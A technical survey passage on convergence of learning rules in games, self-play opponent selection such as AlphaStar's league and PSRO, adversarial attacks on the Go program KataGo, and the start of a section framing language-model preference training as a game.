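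Neither method can beat the first rate in the worst case. In any particular game, the optimistic gradient method eventually converges exponentially, as it does in *xy*, but the speed depends on the payoffs. The second rate is the best possible for methods that use only gradients, although its constant grows with the number of actions.

Optimistic multiplicative weights is the ordinary rule with the latest payoffs counted twice. It suits neural networks because it acts on the logarithms of probabilities, which a network can output directly. Chen and colleagues prove that if some equilibrium uses every action, the current policy converges to equilibrium exponentially fast after an initial period. Their rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium that play approaches, so halving that probability can make convergence eight times slower. This is consistent with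 an earlier result by Cai, Zheng and others (2024) that the method can be arbitrarily slow even with two actions per player. One difficulty is that once an action's probability has fallen almost to zero, it can grow only by a limited factor each round.

In the method behind the last row of the table, both players run optimistic multiplicative weights in the background but play the running average of its recommendations. After round *t*, the first player sees the payoffs *Aȳ*ₜ against the opponent's average. Because payoffs are linear, *t* × *Aȳ*ₜ − (*t* − 1) × *Aȳ*ₜ₋₁ gives the payoffs against the opponent's latest recommendation, which the player feeds to the background algorithm. The algorithm therefore makes the same recommendations as if the players had followed them all along, and the average, which converges, is the current policy. This is a strong result for tabular policies, but with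 neural networks it requires the averaging that the developer wanted to avoid.

Cai and colleagues also argue that a guarantee should hold in every round. It is easy to guarantee a good policy in a single round *T* chosen in advance, because players can run any no-regret method for *T* − 1 rounds and then play the average of their policies from those rounds. A fixed penalty tuned to *T* achieves this weaker guarantee at a rate of (ln *T*)/*T*.

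All these rates assume that players see what every action would have earned. Fiegel and colleagues prove that when players see only the payoff of the action they took, requiring the current policy to converge slows learning. In their example, each player has two actions. The second player's equilibrium policy is always 50/50, while the first player's depends on an unknown number *ε*. When the second player deviates from 50/50 by *δ*, one round provides evidence about *ε* proportional to (*δε*)². At exactly 50/50, the first player learns nothing about *ε* because both of its actions earn the same.

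Detecting *ε* requires the sum of (*δε*)² over all rounds to reach some constant. If the second player may keep deviating by a fixed amount, *T* rounds are enough to detect an *ε* of order *T*^(−1/2), the usual rate for averages. But if the second player's current policy must also converge, *δ* has to shrink. With *δ* of order *T*^(−1/4), the smallest detectable *ε* is also of order *T*^(−1/4), and no choice of *δ* makes both shrink faster. Reaching a gap of 0.01 then takes on the order of 100 million rounds instead of 10,000. The theorem assumes that the first player never sees the opponent's actions. If it did, both players could estimate the payoff table directly and recover the faster rate.

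### A fixed anchor

Magnetic mirror descent applies the pull from the *xy* game to policies. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, define the next policy as the *π* that maximises

Σₐ *π*(*a*)*q*(*a*) − *α* KL(*π*, *ρ*) − (1/*η*) KL(*π*, *π*ₜ)

Here *q*(*a*) is the payoff of action *a* against the opponent's current policy, *ρ* is the anchor, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards good actions, the second penalises distance from the anchor, and the third limits how far one update can go. The solution has a simple form:

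*π*ₜ₊₁(*a*) ∝ [*π*ₜ(*a*) *ρ*(*a*)^(*αη*) exp(*ηq*(*a*))]^(1/(1+*αη*))

Without the pull (*α* = 0), this method is multiplicative weights, which cycles or diverges. With the pull, Sokota and colleagues prove that the current policy converges exponentially fast if the step size *η* is at most *α*/*L*², where *L* measures how strongly one player's policy affects the other's payoffs. Each step divides the divergence from the limit by at least 1 + *ηα*. In the *xy* game, where *L* = 1 and players can choose any number, the corresponding version of the method divides the squared distance from the limit by exactly this factor when *η* = *α*, and no other step size is faster. When *α* = 0.1, steps larger than about 0.2 make play in this game spiral outwards again.

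The limit is not a Nash equilibrium. With a uniform anchor, it is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses better actions more often but still sometimes chooses worse ones. In rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock pays 2 instead of 1, the Nash equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. A uniform anchor of strength 0.1 leads to about 27%, 50% and 23%, with an exploitability of 0.034.

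A weaker pull reduces this error but slows convergence by a much larger factor. In the *xy* game, making the pull ten times weaker brings the limit ten times closer to equilibrium. But the step size must also shrink, and halving the distance to the limit takes 100 times as many steps.

### Moving the anchor

Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, keeps the pull strong and moves the anchor. It was the basis of DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a loop of three steps:

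1. Change the rewards so that players pay for departing from the anchor, which is arbitrary at first.
2. Run the replicator dynamic in the changed game until the policy stops moving.
3. Make that policy the new anchor and repeat.

The replicator dynamic cycles in many zero-sum games, but a penalty for moving away from an anchor policy makes it spiral inward to a limit. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, the first limit has an exploitability of 0.034. Moving the anchor to that limit once gives a new limit with an exploitability of about 0.005.

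Moving the anchor can save many steps in the *xy* game. Suppose the policy starts at distance 1 from equilibrium, with the anchor at the same point, and the anchor moves to the current position every 1,000 steps. With pull strength and step size both 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.001 after 3,000 steps. A fixed anchor would need a pull strength of 0.001 for its limit to be that close to equilibrium, and just halving the distance to that limit would take 1.4 million steps.

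Holeček and Lisý (2026) also note in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, whereas magnetic mirror descent with a fixed anchor is guaranteed to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium. The guarantee for R-NaD applies to an idealised version that solves each changed game exactly, which a neural network does only approximately. DeepNash nevertheless ranked third among the human players on the Gravon platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*.

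An anchor that moves too rarely can harm learning by pulling the policy back towards an outdated one. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared periodic resets with an anchor that follows a running average of the network's parameters. An anchor that resets every *K* updates is *K*/2 updates behind on average but *K* behind just before each reset. In these small experiments, the largest lag determined whether training collapsed into an exploitable policy. When both anchors lagged by 100 updates on average, 10 of 40 runs with resets collapsed, compared with none of 40 with the running average. Over the full range of settings, the two methods did not differ significantly, and more frequent resets removed the gap. In table games, too strong a pull towards the running average sometimes made learning stall at a point where the current policy matched its average but was not an equilibrium.

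### Ordinary policy gradients with enough regularisation

Most reinforcement learning uses policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that did better than expected. The most common is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For years, researchers working on games with hidden information treated PPO as a weak baseline, because plain self-play can cycle. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues noticed in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that PPO already contains all three terms of magnetic mirror descent. It maximises reward and limits the size of each update, and its usual entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, acts much like a pull towards the uniform policy.

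They tested this on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. The games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly but have millions of decision situations. They compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs, trying 50 random settings per algorithm in each game and then rerunning the best five with ten new seeds. PPO, a related method called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent performed best and about equally well. R-NaD and a method based on fictitious play matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. A method that grows a population of policies succeeded only occasionally, and in only one game, while a method based on regret minimisation was not competitive in any.

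Rudolph and colleagues tuned the specialised methods while expecting them to lose. They acknowledge this weakness in the comparison and published every run because of it. Four of the five games resemble one another, each family of methods had a single representative, and training stopped at 10 million steps, when exploitability was still falling. The results are good evidence that earlier studies tuned PPO badly, particularly by giving it too little entropy bonus, but weaker evidence that R-NaD is inferior, since it might do better with longer training or other settings.

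Later work supports the simpler approach. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial efforts had cost millions. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both together. Under the step-size condition for magnetic mirror descent, weaker regularisation can stabilise only smaller steps, so the two should fall together. Ataraxos also searches before each move, so the result is not due to the training method alone.

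Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner only against its current policy, using PPO with an entropy bonus. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The learner ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings of the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

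Straka and colleagues also partly got around the averaging problem by keeping a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 updates. From 4,000 updates onwards, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points, or a score of about 59%. The parameters of nearby versions can evidently be similar enough to average, although this does not reproduce the mixture of policies in the theorems. Nobody has explained when it works. The wins also do not show that the policy is near equilibrium, because Straka and colleagues measured results against particular opponents, not exploitability.

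### Players who know only their own payoffs

The convergence theorems for extragradient, optimistic and anchored updates rely on the game being zero-sum. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule has a comparable guarantee for games in general. A rule is uncoupled if a player's next move can depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current policies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly all the rules discussed so far are uncoupled. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) note that convergence can fail even in games with a single equilibrium.

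Jordan's three-player game illustrates the idea of the proof. The first player wants to differ from the third, the second wants to match the first, and the third wants to match the second. At equilibrium, each player's policy must leave whoever wants to match or differ from that player indifferent between actions. The first player's payoffs therefore determine the third's equilibrium policy, the second's determine the first's, and the third's determine the second's.

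1. Keep the first player's payoffs fixed and vary the others' slightly. The equilibrium policies of the first and second players then range over a small square, while the third player's stays the same.
2. A rule that converges to equilibrium must stand still there. The first player cannot see which of these games it is in, so its rule must stand still at every point of the square.
3. Close to equilibrium, the first player's speed can therefore depend only on the third player's deviation. By the same argument, the second player's speed depends only on the first's deviation, and the third player's only on the second's.
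4. Call the deviations *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃. Their rates of change are *ad*₃, *bd*₁ and *cd*₂ for some constants *a*, *b* and *c*. Differentiating *d*₁ three times gives *abc* × *d*₁, so the deviations grow or shrink at rates equal to the cube roots of *abc*.

Every nonzero real number has three complex cube roots, and at least one of them has a positive real part. Some deviation therefore grows, and play moves away from the equilibrium.

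The theorem assumes a deterministic, smooth rule with no memory beyond the current policies. A technical condition excludes borderline cases such as *abc* = 0. An anchored rule can fall outside the theorem because some equilibria are not fixed points of the rule, but it then converges to something else. The theorem does not apply to two-player zero-sum games because the proof needs a wider family of games.

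Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that players can also reach a pure equilibrium, if the game has one, using randomness and a memory of two rounds. Each player repeats its action if everyone's actions were the same in the last two rounds and its own was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. The players eventually hit a pure equilibrium twice in a row, and then they stay there. But they find it only by chance, which can take a long time. With two players, ten actions each and one pure equilibrium, the chance of hitting it in both of two given random rounds is 1 in 10,000, and the wait grows exponentially with the number of players.

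### Rules that know the whole game

A rule that can use everyone's payoffs could compute an equilibrium and move straight to it. But Milionis and colleagues proved in 2023 that in some games even such a rule cannot meet a stricter standard. In their example, each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. No rule for that game can be continuous, leave every equilibrium fixed, and bring play steadily from every starting point towards the set of equilibria while treating all the equilibria on the loop alike.

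Soleymani and colleagues give a general argument for this kind of obstacle. If such a rule ran long enough, it would move the entire space of policies, which has no holes, into a thin ring around the loop while leaving the loop in place. No continuous rule can do this, just as you can't push a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains why this result is limited. The game is degenerate, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. The theorem also does not apply to a rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium, because such a rule does not treat the equilibria alike. For non-degenerate games, the paper describes two families of continuous rules that always reach equilibrium.

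These rules are hard to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. No known algorithm solves the PPAD-complete problems, the hardest in the class, in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. A learning rule that reached equilibrium in every game in polynomially many steps, each computable in polynomial time, would be such an algorithm. This obstacle applies whatever the players know and whether or not the rule is smooth. It does not rule out fast learning in special classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games, which linear programming solves efficiently, or rules that always converge but sometimes take exponentially long.

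Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even those slow rules cannot exist if each step must be computable in polynomial time, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. They prove this for the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium. Computing one step of that rule gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and they show how to find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. An efficient way to compute the step would therefore be an efficient way to find an equilibrium. They also prove that a rule with efficiently computable steps cannot have an efficiently computable measure of progress that improves at every step until equilibrium, unless PPAD equals a class that most researchers believe is smaller.

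The general conjecture is still open. A standard style of proof would treat the rule as a black box and extract an equilibrium from a manageable number of its steps, but this is unlikely to settle the conjecture. Biggar and colleagues show that, for a convergent rule, all of those steps could be tiny steps of a well-known dynamic, which can be computed without access to the rule.

### Zero-sum games with curved payoffs

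The convergence theorems cover zero-sum games where payoffs are linear in each player's policy, or at least each player's payoff is concave in its own choice. When the policy is a neural network, the payoff is a far more complicated function of the network's parameters. In such games, theorists often settle for a local equilibrium, where no small change improves a player's payoff to first order. Soleymani and colleagues construct a zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is only quadratic. Its local equilibria are one isolated point and a closed loop of six line segments, so the drumskin argument applies again.

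A whole range of nearby quadratic games have the same obstacle, so the loop does not depend on one special choice of game. The theorem covers gradient, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, with fixed or changing step sizes, provided that the update is continuous and deterministic and leaves every local equilibrium fixed. No such method can draw play from all starting points uniformly towards the full set of local equilibria. The theorem does not apply to methods that are random or discontinuous, that settle on one selected equilibrium, or that keep moving along the loop. It rules out a general proof of convergence based on a quantity that falls at every step until play reaches a local equilibrium, but it does not predict that any particular training run will cycle, since neural network training usually samples its games at random.

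## Choosing which past versions to train against in game-playing AI

Anchors and look-ahead steps change how a learner updates. A developer can instead keep the ordinary update and draw opponents from saved checkpoints of the same training run. AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019, trained with almost 900 saved players.

### What a partly trained best response loses

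Fictitious play needs a best response to the opponent's average policy. Deep reinforcement learning approximates the average by drawing a checkpoint at random before each game. It approximates the best response by having the learner play many games against these opponents and update its network with gradient steps that raise its win rate. Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver proposed in 2016, also trains a second network to imitate the learner's past best responses, so that a single network plays the average.

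Leslie and Collins proved in 2006 that fictitious play still converges in two-player zero-sum games if the responses are only approximately best, provided that the errors shrink to zero. Gradient training doesn't guarantee that the errors will shrink, because it mostly finds improvements close to what the learner already does. In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) point out that a policy that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps it takes to build aircraft and use them well.

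It is hard to tell when to stop training. Suppose the best response that training can find against the current policy scores only *g* above the value of the game. If the true best response would score *ε* more, the policy's exploitability is *g* + *ε*, and the developer does not know *ε*.

A learner that takes small steps against its latest version also moves gradually around a cycle, much like the smooth dynamics that circle the equilibrium.

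### Four ways to draw an opponent

The simplest rule is to store no past versions and train the current policy against itself. Its opponent is then always evenly matched, and the moves of both sides can serve as training data.

Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced in 2015, saves checkpoints during training and draws each opponent uniformly from all of them. This guards against forgetting, but the learner adapts slowly to new opponents because, after 100 checkpoints, the newest one appears in only 1% of games. Vinyals and colleagues add that many games are against opponents the learner already beats almost every time.

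They therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which weights the draw by difficulty. A learner *A* meets the saved player *B* with probability

*f*(P[*A* beats *B*]) / Σ_C *f*(P[*A* beats *C*])

where the sum runs over all the saved players *C* and the function *f* turns a win rate into a weight. The default is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, and a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) favours opponents near the learner's own level. The table shows how each rule divides the games among four saved players.

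| Learner's win rate against the saved player | Uniform | (1 − *x*) | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 25% | 16% | 7% | 41% |
| 40% | 25% | 32% | 27% | 47% |
| 5% | 25% | 51% | 67% | 9% |

If win rates follow the S-shaped Elo curve, *x*(1 − *x*) is proportional to the curve's slope, so the learner plays each opponent in proportion to how much a small gain in skill would change its win rate against that opponent.

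Uniform sampling trains a policy for a high average win rate, whereas the default weighting comes closer to training it to do well against its hardest opponent. With the default weighting, Robinson's theorem no longer guarantees convergence, because the opponents don't form the time average that the theorem requires.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, calculates the mixture of opponents from a table of results. An oracle here is any method that returns a best response, such as a reinforcement learning run. The loop has four steps:

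1. Play every stored policy against every other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, for example by finding its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy to best-respond to the resulting mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the store and repeat, until the new policy gains nothing.

If step 2 puts all the weight on the newest policy, PSRO becomes training against the latest version only, and if it weights all policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious self-play. Suppose step 2 uses the Nash equilibrium instead, and the game is rock-paper-scissors with 2 points instead of 1 for a win with rock. Starting with rock, PSRO first adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. The payoff table now covers the whole game, and its equilibrium is to play rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. No response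 gains anything against this mix, so PSRO has found the exact equilibrium after adding two policies, while fictitious play only approaches it.

In a large game, the loop may have to add an enormous number of policies before it stops, and each one takes a training run. The table also grows quickly, reaching 404,550 pairings at 900 policies.

### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues combined several of these rules. Their league has three kinds of agent, all starting from a policy trained to imitate human players. Each agent regularly adds a frozen copy of itself to the league.

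| Agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the human-imitating policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one for each StarCraft race | 35% current main agents, 50% prioritised draw from all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, and sometimes their earlier versions while it wins less than 20% of games | Whenever it adds a copy |
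| League exploiter | 6 | Prioritised draw from all past players | 25% chance when it adds a copy |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Neither has to be a good all-round player. Once a copy of a main exploiter joins the league, the main agents have to learn to beat it. Uniform sampling would make little use of that copy, because one player among 900 appears in about 0.1% of games.

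To compare the rules, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with one race and only main agents. They rated each result over 11,000 games against a set of test agents. They also measured forgetting by the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
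| All past versions, uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The learner that played only against its latest version would beat the uniform sampler about 90% of the time, according to the usual Elo formula. But on average it lost more often than it won against the past version that was hardest for it to beat. Spending half the games on past versions removed this weakness without lowering the rating. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and raised a score for how well the whole league resists exploitation from 6% to 35%. Adding league exploiters as well raised the rating to 1,824 and the score to 62%.

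Human data mattered more than the choice of opponents. The rating was 149 without human data, 1,020 when training started from the human-imitating policy, and 1,400 when there was also a penalty for moving away from that policy. This fixed anchor added 380 points, compared with 284 for both kinds of exploiter together. All four learners in the table had the anchor, so the results may understate how badly a learner without one would forget.

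The full league trained for 44 days and produced agents that ranked above 99.8% of active human players in anonymous online games. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games do not measure how well the agents would perform against someone who played them repeatedly to find a weakness.

### Skill, cycles and the spinning top

Balduzzi and colleagues' split of a game into a transitive and a cyclic part suggests why AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, managed without a league. In an example with three successive versions of a learner, A, B and C, each version's margin against another is its share of wins minus its share of losses. A version's rating is its average margin against all three, including itself.

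| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The differences in rating form the transitive part, which can be thought of as skill. This part contributes 0.1 to B's margin over A and 0.1 to C's margin over B, and it favours C over A by 0.2. Subtracting it leaves the cyclic part, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by 0.3, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each version is more skilled than the last and beats it 70% of the time, but C still loses to A on average.

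If each version gained 0.2 in skill instead of 0.1, C would beat A by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In this example, the newest version beats the oldest whenever the skill gained per version is more than half the strength of the cycle. Training against the latest version therefore works well when skill grows quickly relative to the strength of the cycles the learner passes through.

The same learning rule can make steady progress in one game and cycle in another. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) represents symmetric zero-sum games as combinations of copies of one simple game, the disc game. Each policy in the disc game is a point in the plane, and (*x*₁, *x*₂) earns *x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁ against (*y*₁, *y*₂). The payoff rises fastest in the direction (*y*₂, −*y*₁), which is the opponent's position turned 90° clockwise. A learner that faces its latest version therefore always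 moves at right angles to its own position and circles the centre. If its past positions are spread evenly round the circle, their average is the centre, and a learner that responds to this average gains nothing by moving.

Now suppose that all available policies lie on the line where the second coordinate is 1. The payoff becomes *x*₁ − *y*₁, a pure contest of skill. The learner moves along the line in the same direction forever, whether it trains against old opponents or new ones, so it gains nothing from storing past versions.

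In 2020 Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that real games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many policies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play extremely badly or almost perfectly, but many ways to play at a middling level, each with its own counter. A learner in the wide middle needs a large population of opponents, because a small one covers only part of the cycle and the learner can beat it without becoming more skilled. Near the narrow top, a few opponents are enough. Starting from human play, as AlphaStar did, lets a learner skip some of the widest part. Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in nine games, but they could only sample policies in the larger games, and a different sample could give a different shape.

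On this account, AlphaZero could train against its latest version because skill matters more than cycles in chess and Go. It also helps that both players see the whole board, so there is an equilibrium that needs no randomisation. In StarCraft, by contrast, a player who always opened the same way would be easy to counter. AlphaZero also learns from a search that examines several replies to each move, including some that its latest version would rarely play. Neither the hypothesis nor these features guarantee a result close to equilibrium, and Go provides a counterexample.

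### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure the amount of search, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. The adversary could beat KataGo even at ten million visits, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

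The attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, and the adversary captures it. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so Go contains a strong cycle that KataGo never encountered in training. If players draw colours at random, the game is symmetric and its value is zero, so a 97% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. KataGo was therefore not close to equilibrium, despite its great average strength.

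KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, 0.08% at first, from hand-written positions containing such rings. Later networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these networks and against two defences of their own. The first defence alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

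| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network, different kind of attack | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, tenth adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
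| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, though it won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 visits per move. The attack in the second row, which did not use rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

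The nine-round experiment resembles small-scale PSRO and did not cycle. By the end of each round, the defender could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and most new adversaries could beat all the earlier defenders. But the defender remained exploitable because each adversary found another variant of the ring. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle, whereas the defender had to learn them one by one. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, which limited how many variants the defender saw.

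Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is not the cause. They think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and the same blind spots gives the learner little reason to explore. But the defenders kept failing even when their training data included ring attacks, so part of the problem may be how neural networks generalise. If so, a better rule for choosing opponents will help only if it supplies far more variety. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, and trying PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, though they tested neither of those two methods on Go. The newest KataGo network in their experiments dates from May 2024.

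### When old opponents are worth the games

Games against old versions take training time, and several studies from 2026 tested whether they help enough to justify that time when training is limited. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents for a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Each agent trained for 320,000 games, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. The agents then played against three copies of the strongest scripted opponent, a matchup in which an equally strong player would win 25% of games. A PPO agent trained against its current policy won 43.5%, an agent trained against earlier checkpoints won 40.6%, and one trained only against that scripted opponent won 37.8%.

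Patwa suggests that old checkpoints waste games on mistakes the learner has already corrected. The first two methods ranked in the same order against two weaker scripted opponents and with a second learning algorithm. However, each result comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games, so a gap of 2.9 points could be due to chance. The methods also learned from different amounts of data, because an agent that plays itself can learn from all four seats, while one that trains against the scripted opponent learns from only one.

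*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing training opponents in a game where one drone tries to keep another in view while the other tries to escape. With the same amount of data, learners trained against the latest version, past versions drawn uniformly, or past versions prioritised by how often the learner failed against them. After 30,000 updates, the policies from all three methods played one another. Training against the latest version gave the best average result in both roles. But the prioritised pursuers did better against the evaders that had trained on past versions, and a scripted pursuer kept the latest-version evaders in view 12% of the time, compared with 6% and 5% for the other two groups. The ranking is tentative because each method had only two runs.

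Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of strong performance and forgetting in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, where they trained a controller for two turbines against an adversary that falsified its sensor readings. The best controller trained only against the latest adversary produced about 8% more power than the standard strategy, even under the worst attack they tried. The other controllers they tested lost 32% and 39% in their worst cases. But some later controllers in the same sequence forgot how to operate with accurate sensors, and Quick and colleagues think that probably none of their training methods would ever converge. The 8% gain depended on testing every version against all the adversaries and choosing the best, which was not the last one trained.

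Opponents from outside the learner's own history can help more than additional checkpoints. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones against their own checkpoints 75% of the time and otherwise against a fixed pool of 20 policies, some trained to fly alone and others in groups of four. They drew checkpoint number *k* with probability proportional to *k*^0.9, so the newer half of the roughly 55 checkpoints supplied about 74% of the checkpoint opponents.

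In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, agents that trained only against their own checkpoints completed about 80% of the race on average, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. Adding the fixed pool gave the highest completion rate of any method and a faster average lap of 4.96 seconds. The test favoured this method somewhat, because many of the opponents were of the same two kinds as those in the pool. Geles and colleagues did not test training against only the latest version. The closest comparison is the agents trained in groups of four, which met only one another's current policies. They avoided their training partners almost perfectly, but when one raced copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%.

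Fighting games are a harder test because success depends on reading and countering the opponent. The FightLadder benchmark evaluates two-player training methods by Elo rating and by how well the trained agents resist exploitation. Its developers reported in 2024 that, without human knowledge or demonstrations, it was difficult to train an agent that could not be exploited. AlphaStar also depended on human data.

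### Measuring progress when ratings mislead

An Elo rating gives each player one number, so it cannot represent a cycle. Suppose a learner rotates through three policies, each of which beats the one before it 70% of the time, and the developer rates each new version only against its predecessor. A 70% win rate corresponds to a gain of 147 points. The fourth version is identical to the first but is rated about 440 points higher, which implies that it would beat the first 93% of the time.

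Rating all the versions in one tournament fixes this case, because the three policies then receive equal ratings. It does not fix the earlier example, where the ratings rise from A to B to C even though C loses to A.

The pursuit experiment shows that results against the latest opponent can be misleading. In two runs that trained only against the latest version, the final pursuers kept the final evaders in view 91% and 79% of the time, up from 16% at the start. But against an evader saved after 10,000 updates, the pursuers peaked at 73% and 71% at that same point in training, then fell to 54% and 43% by the end. The evaders also got worse. A scripted pursuer saw them 4% of the time after 5,000 updates and 12% at the end.

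Ratings can also distort training itself. The poker program AlphaHoldem keeps only its highest-rated checkpoints as opponents, so it could discard a player that, like the Go adversary, has a low rating but beats the best player. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) extends this program and adds a separate buffer of past checkpoints, as well as hand-written weak players, to expose the learner to more styles of play.

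Playing the current policy against all its predecessors detects forgetting. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a member of the league. The equilibrium put most of its weight on recent members, which is good evidence that the league was not cycling. Neither test can detect a weakness that no stored policy exploits.

Exploitability covers such weaknesses, but measuring it requires finding the best response among all possible policies. Murgoci and colleagues note that this can be computed exactly in Kuhn and Leduc poker, which use only a few cards. For a game the size of Go, researchers have to freeze the policy and train an adversary against it. The adversary's winnings, beyond the value of the game, are a lower bound on exploitability. The bound depends on how long the adversary trains, how much search the frozen policy uses,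 and whether the adversary can consult the frozen policy's network.

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defender is robust. In the nine-round Go experiment, the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, which made those defenders look more robust than the rest. The adversary from round 9, which trained for longer, beat all three defenders even when they searched deeply.

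## Language models trained against their earlier versions

The rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rules exist for a language model's answers, so developers have a judge compare them. The judge may be a person, a model trained to predict people's choices, or a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. A model that trains on comparisons between its own answers is playing a game against its earlier versions, and the judge's preferences set the payoffs.

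### How preference training becomes a game

Two policies answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. Let P(*y* ≻ *y*′) be the probability that the judge prefers answer *y* to answer *y*′. The two policies' chances of winning add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each gives a symmetric zero-sum game whose actions are whole answers. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. A policy's exploitability is how far its best opponent's win rate against it exceeds 50%.

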